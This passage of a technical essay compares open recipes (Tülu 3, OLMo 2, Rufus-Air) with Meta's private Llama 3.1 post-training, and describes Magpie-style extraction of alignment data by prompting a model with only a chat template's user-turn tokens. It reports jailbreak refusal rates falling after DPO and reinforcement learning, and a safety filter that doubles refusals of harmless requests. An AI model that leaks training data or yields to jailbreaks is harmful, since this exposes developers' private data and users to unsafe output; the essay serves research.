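Outsiders can't check these results directly either, because Meta's safety tests are internal. The tests contain over 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Meta acknowledges that nobody else can reproduce the numbers, so it doesn't name the competing models in its comparisons.

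Meta released one model trained partly on the private safety data. Llama Guard 3, a version of the 8B model, classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and identifies the type of harm. An outsider could use it to sort new safety examples. In Meta's tests it identified about 93 per cent of unsafe English text but only about 80 per cent in other languages. As a filter on the 405B model, it reduced unsafe answers in English by 86 per cent but roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests. It can't replace the unreleased reward model, because it doesn't rank safe answers by quality.

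### What outsiders still lack

| Item | What Meta published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Broad categories, average lengths and a few examples | The full set and its size |
| SFT answers | How models wrote them and how Meta filtered them | The answers themselves |
| Preference pairs | The rating scale and the share of each category | The chosen, rejected and edited answers |
| Reward model | How Meta trained and used it | The weights |
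| Annotator instructions | The general task, and the existence of a tone guideline | The text |
| Safety examples | The types of prompt and some ways of generating them | The examples and their proportions |
| Intermediate models | How Meta trained the two experts | The weights |

Of these, the reward model would probably be the most useful to people adapting Llama, since they could use it for rejection sampling on their own prompts. People studying why the model behaves as it does might learn more from the annotator instructions.

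Companies other than Meta may also have a copy of the instructions. In Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*, Lambert notes that Scale AI, which supplies training data, claimed credit as a partner in the post-training. Meta thanks Scale AI in a long list of partners in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), but doesn't say what the company did.

### How the European index describes Llama

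Meta's technical report for *Llama 3.1* gives the composition of the preference and SFT data, names several public sources and describes how Meta filtered the examples. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for the model is therefore wrong, taken literally, when it says that the report gives some details about architecture but "none about data used for pre and post-training". The entry also says that no information is available on instruction tuning, which is wrong for the same reason.

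However, the index correctly records that Meta did not release the data. Its criterion requires the sources to be comprehensively documented and available, and a table of percentages doesn't meet it. Partial credit might be justified, since the index can accept a description of the filtering method as disclosure. Someone who relied on the entry would miss a detailed recipe that they could try with other data.

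The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3* entry, which covers the April release, is closer to the truth. It notes that there was no paper and says that the model card has no detail whatsoever on training data. The card does have one sentence mentioning public datasets and 10 million human-annotated examples, but that is too little to rebuild a dataset from.

Later releases were not necessarily better documented. For Llama 3.3, a 70B model from December 2024, the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry reports that the only information on the fine-tuning data is an assurance about their quality. The Index also found no Hugging Face page for a base model. Outsiders who wanted to repeat the post-training could start from the Llama 3.1 70B base model, but they would need to know whether Meta had started from it too.

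## Rebuilding the alignment training from public data

Nobody outside Meta can repeat the post-training of Llama 3.1, but anyone can download its base models and post-train them on other data. The Allen Institute for AI did this in November 2024 with Tülu 3. At the time, none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, had published its post-training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes the whole process, and the institute released the data, the code and a checkpoint from every stage. Tülu 3 is a good test of whether public data can replace Meta's private data, because it starts from the same base models as Meta's instruct models, so any difference between them comes from post-training.

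### Choosing skills and collecting prompts

The team first listed the skills it wanted: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, following instructions, chat and safety. It picked tests for each skill and checked the scores throughout development. It also set aside more tests for every skill except safety and didn't look at those scores until the models were finished. Otherwise the team might have chosen data that helped only on the tests it kept checking.

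The team trained Llama 3.1 on its previous dataset, Tülu 2, and compared its scores with those of the best models to find which skills needed more data. It then trained a specialist model for each weak skill, without regard to other skills, to estimate how high the score could go. For the final mixture, it combined the specialists' data and added or cut datasets whenever a skill fell behind.

The team had 23 million candidate prompts, most of them from a single mathematics collection, and used 939,344 for SFT. These included 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4 from the public WildChat collection, 9,500 requests from paid annotators, and about 111,000 prompts on safety and other requests a model should decline.

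Where public prompts were scarce, GPT-4o generated new ones. A model asked many times for a mathematics problem tends to repeat itself, so each request included a different persona, such as a machine learning researcher, from a list of about 250,000.

The team excluded some popular data because of licensing. It rejected ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared them had never agreed to their release or use in training.

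The team generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. Otherwise GPT-4o wrote a new one, except for the new Python problems, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved. The team also deleted answers that mentioned AI models or their developers, presumably so that Tülu 3 wouldn't identify itself as ChatGPT.

### Removing test questions

Public datasets often contain questions from the tests developers use to evaluate their models. A model trained on those questions can score well from memory, so developers search for and remove them, a step called decontamination.

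The Tülu 3 team counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell in runs of eight or more that also appeared in a training prompt. The team treated a dataset as contaminated if it contained more than 2 per cent of the questions in any test. It dropped every dataset contaminated with questions from the reserved tests. For the other tests, it dropped the contaminated dataset if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching examples.

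Some overlaps were very large. The coding dataset Evol CodeAlpaca matched 70.7 per cent of the questions in HumanEval, a standard programming test. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, matched 90.3 per cent of Do-Anything-Now, a test made of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), probably because people had pasted the same jailbreaks into chatbots. Tülu 3's scores fell slightly after decontamination, as they would if the model had been answering some questions from memory.

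This kind of matching misses reworded questions. The team also tried comparing meanings instead of words, but could not reliably tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. Matching words can also produce false alarms. In *Rufus-Air*, a more recent recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found 11,874 training examples that seemed to match a software engineering test, but they traced the matches to routine testing code in one task and kept the examples.

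Nobody outside Meta can run these checks on Llama's alignment data.

### From example answers to checkable rewards

Lambert and colleagues removed one part of the SFT data at a time and retrained the 8B model to learn what each part contributed. The model's MATH score fell from 31.5 to 23.5 without the mathematics data. Removing the safety data lowered its safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 but barely changed most other scores. A team that disagreed with Tülu 3's refusals could therefore probably replace the safety data without much harm to the model's other skills.

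Training can finish despite mistakes at this stage. The team found that models trained with its own code scored lower than models trained elsewhere, and traced the gap to how the software averaged the loss. In some configurations it gave every example equal weight, so a token in a 10-token answer counted a hundred times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Chance also affects the scores. Three 70B runs that differed only in their random seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so a gain of a point or two after adding new data may not be due to the data.

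For the preference data, the team collected answers to each prompt from four models drawn at random from a pool that included 22 outside models. Including an answer from Tülu 3's own SFT model for some prompts improved the results. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average as the chosen answer and a random lower-rated one as the rejected answer. The final sets had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B. Adding new prompts helped more than adding pairs for old prompts, and 383,000 pairs built from 64,000 prompts did no better than one pair per prompt.

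Ordinary DPO didn't help at first. In an early experiment it lowered the average score from 55.7 to 55.2. The team got 57.3 with a variant that divides each answer's change in log probability by the answer's length in tokens:

−log σ( β/|chosen| · log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β/|rejected| · log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the two answers. Dividing by these lengths counteracts the tendency of human and AI judges to favour long answers. It also makes the numbers much smaller, which helps explain why the team set β to 5 where Meta used 0.1. The same variant scored only 46.8 with a lower β and more passes through the data, so the settings mattered more than the choice of method.

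Lambert and colleagues gained very little from rejection sampling, a central step in Meta's recipe, for the computing power it took. They found that publicly available models could struggle to pick the best of several answers, so Meta's private reward model may be one of the harder parts of the recipe to replace.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Training maximises

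v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where v is 10 if the answer y to prompt x is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The team used 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. This method doesn't need a reward model, but too much of it still does damage. As the model drifted further from its starting point, its average score across all the tests usually fell.

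Prompts for this stage also have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the model can't learn which answer was better. Amazon's team therefore dropped prompts that its model already solved more than 80 per cent of the time and, in most stages, prompts it never solved.

### How Tülu 3 compares with Meta's models

Lambert and colleagues ran both families of models through the same tests:

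| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.2 | 71.2 | 83.1 | 85.3 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 29.1 | 20.2 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.0 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 69.0 | 71.9 | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 62.6 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
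| MATH (competition problems) | 43.7 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 83.9 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 88.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 34.5 | 24.2 | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 85.5 | 75.2 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
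| Average | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |

Tülu 3 has the higher average at both sizes, but its lead depends heavily on chat and safety. Without those two rows, the 8B model would lead by only half a point, and the 70B model would trail by 0.3. On knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code taken together, the public data did about as well as Meta's private data.

The safety lead also needs some qualification. Two of the six safety tests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, come from the same projects as much of Tülu 3's safety training data, so the model was trained on similar prompts. The lead varies by test and model size too. At 70B, Tülu 3 refused 67.7 per cent of the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, while Llama refused 80.0 per cent. At 405B, a size the team added later, the safety scores were 86.7 for Tülu 3 and 86.8 for Llama.

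The scores after each stage show that DPO added most to the 8B model once SFT was done:

| Test, 8B model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

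The 70B model's average score rose from 72.6 to 76.2 with DPO and didn't change with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts included the official GSM8K and MATH training questions, and instructions built from IFEval's list of constraint types, so gains on those three tests come partly from training on very similar material.

Safety was best after SFT and then declined. The 8B model refused 88.3 per cent of the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks after SFT, 69.7 per cent after DPO and 62.0 per cent at the end of training. This may be because harmlessness was not one of the four qualities GPT-4o rated. Olmo 3 Instruct lost only about two points on its own safety tests.

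Tülu 3 fell behind Meta's models on the tests the team had set aside. The 8B model averaged 34.2 against 36.4 for Meta's, and the 70B model averaged 47.2 against 51.3. Tülu 3 scored higher only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On a hard coding test, the 8B model scored 7.4 and Meta's scored 15.5.

The largest gap at 70B was in DeepMind Mathematics, at 49.8 against 62.4. The team traced a cause to its own choice to train on MATH, which had taught the models to write in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use, even when a question didn't call for it. This disrupted both their reasoning and the program that extracted their answers. Instruction-following also generalized poorly. The 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval but 24.3 on a new test with unfamiliar constraints, though Meta's model fell almost as far, from 80.6 to 26.1.

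These results are less favourable to public data than the first table, and probably a better guide to ordinary use, because the team hadn't tuned the models to these tests. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since nobody outside Meta knows whether Meta used any of the same tests while developing Llama.

### Later recipes, from OLMo 2 to Rufus-Air

The recipe also worked on a different base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute adapted it for OLMo 2, whose pre-training data are public as well, and reports instruct models competitive with open-weight ones of similar size. The sizes of the OLMo 2 sets are a useful scale for later recipes:

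| Model | SFT examples | DPO pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 |
| OLMo 2 | 939,000 | 378,000 | 29,900 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | 9,014,929 | None | About 250,000, plus agent tasks |

The data for Olmo 3 are called Dolci. Ettinger and colleagues made separate Dolci sets for models that reason at length before answering, for ordinary instruct models, and for reinforcement learning directly on the base model. The instruct set has more than twice as many SFT examples as Tülu 3 and nearly six times as many reinforcement learning prompts, but slightly fewer preference pairs.

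NVIDIA has published even more. It released over 40 million examples for its Llama-Nemotron models, which *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) called the largest open post-training collection. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) came with new SFT and reinforcement learning data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) added environments for training agents, simulated tasks in which a model takes actions and receives a score. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) added more data for both SFT and reinforcement learning.

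All three Nemotron 3 releases also include the base model and, unlike Meta's releases, the reward model used in reinforcement learning. But the published training data may be incomplete, as it was for the earlier Nemotron Nano 9B v2.

Fully open models now compete with open-weight ones on some skills. *Apertus 1.5* reports that its 8B model follows instructions better than any other model in its comparison, which included the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Olmo 3 was the strongest fully open model in that size class at mathematics and code.

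Rufus-Air is the most direct successor to the Tülu 3 experiment, because its developers also took another company's base model and tried to beat that company's own post-training. The base was GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion parameters. All the SFT data came from 17 public datasets, and the team paid for no new human annotation. The team finished with reinforcement learning against a public reward model instead of DPO.

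Rufus-Air beat the official GLM-4.5-Air on 19 of 20 benchmarks, losing only on creative writing (53.0 against 60.3). It won narrowly on one mathematics competition (86.7 against 86.5) and by a wide margin on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions (76.9 against 33.6). It was already ahead on four of the five benchmarks the team checked before any reinforcement learning, so much of the improvement came from the public SFT data.

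The official model is about a year older, though, and several of the public datasets contain answers from models that came out after it. Rufus-Air's last stage was also meant to make answers harmless as well as helpful, but none of the 20 benchmarks tests safety, so the published scores don't show whether that worked or whether the model refuses the same requests as the official one.

### Dependence on stronger models

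Anyone can download Tülu 3's data, but much of the alignment in the data came from OpenAI's models. GPT-4 wrote the WildChat answers. GPT-4o wrote many of the others, including new responses to one of the main sets of safety prompts, and judged most of the preference pairs. Which requests Tülu 3 refuses therefore depends partly on choices OpenAI made using private data. The comparison with Meta isn't fully independent either, because two of Meta's Llama 3.1 instruct models were among the 22 models that supplied candidate answers.

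More recent recipes rely less on closed models. The answers in Rufus-Air's data came largely from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. A team can keep a copy of an open-weight teacher, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one. Lambert and colleagues had already replaced some models in an older pipeline because they were no longer accessible. But the developers of open-weight teachers mostly keep their alignment data private too, and the teachers' licence terms can carry over to the data they generate. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that models trained on one NVIDIA dataset inherit conditions from Qwen and DeepSeek if anyone distributes them.

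Some recipes depend even more on the teacher. In *Typhoon-S* (2026), a recipe for a Thai assistant, a Qwen3 teacher guides the smaller model token by token during the second stage of training. The training data are public, but this guidance comes from the teacher's weights, so reading the data would reveal only part of what the assistant learned.

Supporters of open recipes can reply that anyone can read and change the data, wherever they came from. Users can look up which requests GPT-4o declined for Tülu 3, delete the refusals they disagree with, write new ones and retrain. Researchers can also compare the published checkpoints, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) does to test whether post-training makes models invent more references. AMD likewise released checkpoints from every major stage of its latest model, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).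 Meta has released neither the alignment data nor the intermediate checkpoints for its instruct models.

The reply is convincing for behaviour that a reader can spot in individual examples, such as a refusal or a particular tone. It is weaker for a slight bias spread over hundreds of thousands of GPT-4o's ratings, which few people would notice by reading them. Changing the judge is one way to look for such a bias. Lambert and colleagues tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, so no single judge was essential to those scores. But all five came from OpenAI or Meta, so we can't tell from this experiment what a judge without private alignment data would have preferred.

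Checkable rewards avoid this problem for mathematics, code and word counts, because a program can check the answer without passing on another model's opinions. A program can't check in the same way whether a model should help someone who asks how phishing emails fool people, and open recipes still get most of their answers to such questions from other companies' models.

### The cost of rerunning a recipe

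A university group could afford to repeat the final training runs in the published recipe for Tülu 3 8B, and perhaps those for the 70B model. The 8B runs add up to about 860 GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour), including training the reward model that the team used to set up reinforcement learning. The 70B runs took about 7,300 GPU-hours. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, that is roughly $1,700 for the 8B model and $15,000 for the 70B.

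Skipping reinforcement learning would save a lot of GPU time. This stage took about 60 per cent of the GPU time for the 8B model and raised the average score by 0.4 points. For the 70B model, it took about 40 per cent and didn't raise the average.

Rufus-Air is far more expensive. Its SFT stage ran on 512 GPUs for about 13 days. That is roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $320,000 at the same price, not counting seven further stages of reinforcement learning. Teaching the model to write software also required a service that could run around 10,000 isolated test computers at once, which costs about $10,000 a month to maintain. Chang and colleagues at Amazon describe the recipe as within reach of teams outside the leading laboratories, by which they mean teams with tens of eight-GPU machines.

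A team repeating the recipe could spend less than Amazon did by making one pass through the SFT data instead of three, which would cost about $108,000. Test scores stopped improving during the first pass, and the checkpoint Amazon carried forward came from about halfway through the three-pass run.

These figures leave out the experiments that produced the recipes, such as the runs with different data, settings and random seeds. Repeating a recipe doesn't require such experiments, but they are needed to change the data, which is the main advantage of having it. Even the developers run short of computing power at the largest model sizes. Lambert and colleagues had 256 GPUs for the 405B model and still ended its reinforcement learning after 75 steps for this reason, while its MATH score was still rising.

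NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) is an extreme case of training that very few groups could repeat even though the data is public. Under a licence that allows almost any use, NVIDIA released the SFT and reinforcement learning data for a model that writes olympiad proofs. The training is hard to repeat because the model is a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. Most people could still use the data to train a smaller model.

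### Which kind of reproduction this is

Public data have reproduced Meta's post-training only in the loosest of the three senses, which is reaching similar benchmark scores by a different method. Tülu 3 reached similar scores on the benchmarks its developers used during development and came fairly close on those they held out. Rufus-Air did so more convincingly for a stronger model, at least on the abilities its team measured. For these abilities, the missing alignment data are no longer much of an obstacle to a team that can pay for the computing.

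Nobody has reproduced the weights of Llama's instruct models, and these recipes aren't designed to. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 can be rerun from their published data, but results vary between random seeds, so even a careful rerun would probably give a slightly different model.

Tülu 3 also differs from Llama in what it refuses. On HarmBench, one of the six safety tests, the 8B Tülu 3 model refused every request that would violate copyright and 80 per cent of those for misinformation, while Meta's refused 75 and 67 per cent. Tülu 3 would therefore be a poor substitute for Llama in a study of why Llama refuses what it does, though someone might prefer Tülu 3's behaviour. A team that wanted to match Llama's behaviour would need many more examples of it, and the obvious source is the released instruct model.

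## Generating substitute alignment data from the released model

Meta trained its instruct models on private alignment data, so the text they write should reflect some of that data. In 2024 Xu and colleagues introduced Magpie, a method for collecting such text using only the downloaded weights and the chat template. The model writes both the requests and the answers.

### How Magpie works

A chat program normally puts the user's message into the chat template before the model replies. Magpie interrupts this process:

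1. The program gives the model only the tokens that open a user's turn, with no message after them. The model continues the text, and what it writes is a user's request. The program stops when the model produces the token that ends a turn.
2. The program puts this request into the complete template, and the model answers it as if a person had asked.
3. After many repetitions, filters remove poor or repeated examples.

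In step 1 the model might write, "My landlord has kept my deposit for two months. How should I word a reminder?" In step 2 it would write the reminder. The requests differ from one run to the next because the program picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Xu and colleagues also raised the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more common. This made the requests more varied and difficult but slightly lowered their quality. For the answers they always took the most probable token, reasoning that it was more likely to come from the model's training data.

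To filter the data, Llama 3 8B rated the quality and difficulty of each request, and a public reward model scored the answers. The main dataset from the 70B model excludes repeated requests, requests of below-average quality, and answers with very low scores. It contains the 300,000 remaining examples with the longest answers.

A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's turn, can steer Magpie towards a subject such as mathematics, or towards another language. In *Self-Instruct*, an older method, a model reads sample requests and writes more like them. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to generate 100,000 examples with each method. The model trained on Magpie's data scored 20.17 on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained on Self-Instruct's data scored 7.21. They found that Self-Instruct's requests mostly followed the patterns of the samples. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026)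 adapts Magpie to models that take images. The model writes a question about a picture and then answers it.

Generating 1,000 examples cost $0.12 with the 8B model and $1.10 with the 70B model, so a million would cost $120 or $1,100. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers. On four GPUs, the 70B model took 3.5 hours to write a million requests and 150 hours to answer them. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human preference example costs $1.30, so $1,100 would buy fewer than 850.

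### Why the model writes the user's part

An instruct model predicts the next token regardless of whose turn it is. Throughout post-training, the tokens that open a user's turn came just before a request, so the model is most likely to continue them with a request. These tokens almost never appear in pre-training text, so they are also a strong cue for alignment data in particular.

Barbero and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 13B, whose SFT data are public. They generated 1,000 texts by prompting the model with only the token that starts any document, and 1,000 more by adding the opening of a user's turn. They scored how similar each text was to the closest SFT example, with 1 as the highest score. The average score was 0.857 without the user's opening and 0.892 with it.

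It is less obvious how the model learns to write requests at all. SFT usually trains only on the answer, and developers leave the request out of the loss. Barbero and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that learning an answer can also make its question more likely. Suppose one training step on a question Q and answer A changes the weights from θ to θ′. Then, approximately,

log P(Q; θ′) − log P(Q; θ) ≈ η · [∇ log P(A | Q; θ)] · [∇ log P(Q; θ)],

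where η is the size of the step and each ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. If the two directions are similar, their product is positive and the question becomes more likely too. This seems plausible for a mathematics problem, for example, because the answer repeats many of the numbers and terms in the question.

### Training Llama 3's base model on the results

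Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the April 2024 Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 filtered examples from the 70B instruct model and compared the result with Meta's 8B instruct model. They also trained a version with 150,000 additional examples of mathematics, code and reasoning, generated using system prompts.

| Test | Magpie | Magpie with added reasoning data | Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
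| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 25.08 | Not reported | 22.92 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 18.9 | Not reported | 20.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.92 | 63.08 | 71.72 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.25 | 65.65 | 67.82 |
| Average of seven tests of knowledge and reasoning | 61.58 | 64.21 | 66.13 |

On chat benchmarks, Magpie was far better than the public data of the time. A model trained on WildChat, the best public SFT dataset in the comparison, scored 14.62 on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.7 on Arena-Hard. Some of Magpie's success came from using a larger teacher, but even a model trained on 300,000 filtered examples from the 8B instruct model scored 22.66 and 14.9.

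Mathematics was Magpie's main weakness, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small number of reasoning problems among the requests. The added data closed nearly two thirds of the gap to Meta's model on GSM8K, but training on OpenHermes 2.5, a public dataset, gave a higher score of 67.02. For mathematics, a team in 2024 had little reason to prefer data from Llama to this existing dataset.

### What a GPT judge can show

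AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a GPT model to pick the better of two answers to the same request. Unlike GSM8K, these tests have no list of correct answers, so a wrong answer can win if it sounds confident and is well organised.

Magpie's filter had also selected for longer responses, which AI judges tend to favour. Before the adjustment for length, the Magpie model won 29.47 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and Meta's model won 22.57 per cent, a lead of 6.9 points. The adjustment cut the lead to 2.2 points, which is small given that the reported uncertainty on each unadjusted score is about 1.3 points.

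These comparisons were against GPT-4 Turbo. After DPO on more Magpie data, Xu and colleagues' best 8B model reached an adjusted score of 50.10, so the judge preferred the two models about equally often. The score shows that the 8B model writes the kind of reply the judge prefers, which is useful to know about a chat assistant. It is weak evidence that the model is accurate or as capable as GPT-4 Turbo.

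Another experiment suggests that much of this style came from Llama's answers. Xu and colleagues kept the requests written by the 8B model but had a Qwen model of similar strength answer them. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by a third, from 22.66 to 15.01, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 14.9 to 13.7. They conclude that Magpie depends little on which model writes the answers. That is reasonable given the Arena-Hard result, but less so given the AlpacaEval 2 result.

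### Matching the text to the original data

Xu and colleagues suspected that Llama partly remembered the requests it had seen in training, but they couldn't check. Barbero and colleagues checked this for OLMo 2 by generating a million texts with the 13B model and searching its 939,000 SFT examples for the closest match to each.

Earlier studies usually scored two texts on how similar their spelling was. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. A common rule treats a score above 0.9 as a match, and by this rule the OLMo 2 texts contained almost no training data.

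Barbero and colleagues compared the texts by meaning instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a similarity score. The researchers read pairs of texts at different scores and chose 0.95 as the minimum score for a match.

The two methods can give very different scores to the same output. In one case, OLMo 2 wrote an arithmetic question from its training data with the right answer but different wrong options, and its output scored 0.986 for meaning and 0.699 for spelling. In another, the model repeated a loan problem almost word for word but left out the answer options and the working, and its output scored 0.97 for meaning and 0.43 for spelling.

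From such results, Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by spelling undercounts the extracted data at least tenfold. In their summary for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, they go further and claim that models leak at least ten times more training data than previously believed. The general point is convincing, but the figure of ten depends on both cut-offs, and the 0.95 cut-off is less strict than it sounds because text generated without the user's opening averages 0.857.

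A match in meaning also doesn't prove that the model copied a particular example. In one match, Emily was 54 inches tall in the generated problem and 55 inches tall in the training problem. The model may have remembered the training problem or learned the pattern from many similar ones. Which of these happened would matter a great deal in a dispute over whether a model had leaked a specific record. It doesn't matter to someone who wants substitute training data, since either problem can be used to train the same skill.

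The chat template can also make a model appear to have memorised less. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) used the standard test, which gives a model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. Adding a chat template greatly reduced measured memorisation in every model, because it put an assistant token in the middle of a text that had none in training. The template does help extract alignment data, because those data had the same tokens in the same places during training.

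### Retraining OLMo 2 on extracted data

Barbero and colleagues then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model twice, once on the original SFT data and once on about 930,000 extracted examples that they had filtered and processed with Google's Gemini 2.5.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
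| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5 | 59.2 |

The extracted data roughly matched or beat the original on six of the eight tests, with about two thirds as many tokens. The large loss was on IFEval, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model generated too few requests with checkable instructions. If so, adding such requests from a public dataset might fix the problem. None of the eight tests measures safety.

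A similar method worked for reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 7B base model on 57,000 public problems, had the trained model write new problems, and used Gemini 2.5 to remove invalid or incorrect ones. A fresh copy of the base model trained on 57,000 of the new problems did about as well on four mathematics benchmarks as the model trained on the public ones. They also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, another model trained with reinforcement learning, could repeat some of its training questions word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the questions.

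### Distillation as indirect reuse

Many developers use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). The Tülu 3 team, for example, used GPT-4o as a teacher. Barbero and colleagues argue that if the teacher repeats its training data, the student is partly training on that data too. Their method works only on open-weight models, where users control the chat template.

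In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how much exact wording passes from teacher to student. They fine-tuned a 12B teacher on a million web passages and trained a 1.4B student to match the teacher's token probabilities. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a small model trained directly on the same text had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them.

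In a second version, the student trained on text the teacher had written, as in Magpie, and the number rose by a factor of 2.7, to 50. That is still very few, even though Borkar and colleagues had prompted the teacher with the real opening of each passage, which an outsider without the training data couldn't do.

This is consistent with the OLMo 2 results, because Borkar and colleagues counted only exact wording, and in web text rather than alignment data. Together, the two studies suggest that a student learns the kinds of problem and answer in its teacher's data much more readily than the exact text. That helps a team that needs a substitute, although whether the team may legally use the teacher's output for this purpose is a separate question.

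### Coverage and refusals

Nobody outside Meta can measure how much of Llama 3's alignment data its instruct models reproduce, because that data isn't public. The OLMo 2 results make it likely that Llama 3 reproduces some of it, but they don't show how much or which parts.

Even for OLMo 2, when Barbero and colleagues searched the million generated texts for the best match to each SFT example, they found a very close match for only some examples. An example was more likely to have a close match if similar text appeared in earlier training, or if the SFT data contained many versions of the same problem.

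Generating more text should improve coverage, though perhaps slowly. Ten times as much unfiltered data from Llama 3 8B raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 21.99 to 22.96. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that variety declines when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly without seeing its earlier output. Magpie collects requests this way. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), models left to generate freely produce too many examples of skills they already have. Raising the temperature made the examples look more varied but not reliably more useful for training.

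Refusals are particularly hard to collect through ordinary sampling, because people ask for dangerous things much less often than for recipes or essays. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that synthetic data are most useful for rare, difficult and safety-relevant cases, which such sampling reaches least often.

Xu and colleagues' safety check suggests that these cases are rare. They ran Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, on the million examples from the 70B model. It flagged about 0.65 per cent as potentially harmful, but two thirds of these were only specialised advice, such as medical or legal answers. The remaining 0.21 per cent is about 2,000 examples in the full dataset, or about 600 in a random sample of 300,000. By comparison, Tülu 3's SFT data included about 111,000 prompts on safety and other requests to decline.

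The actual number of refusals could be higher or lower than 600, because a flagged example may contain a harmful answer instead of a refusal, and a model sometimes refuses a harmless request that the classifier wouldn't flag. But the filters probably removed many refusals. Xu and colleagues list refusals and repetitions among the low-quality answers that a reward score can screen out, and choosing the longest answers tends to exclude short refusals such as "I can't help with that".

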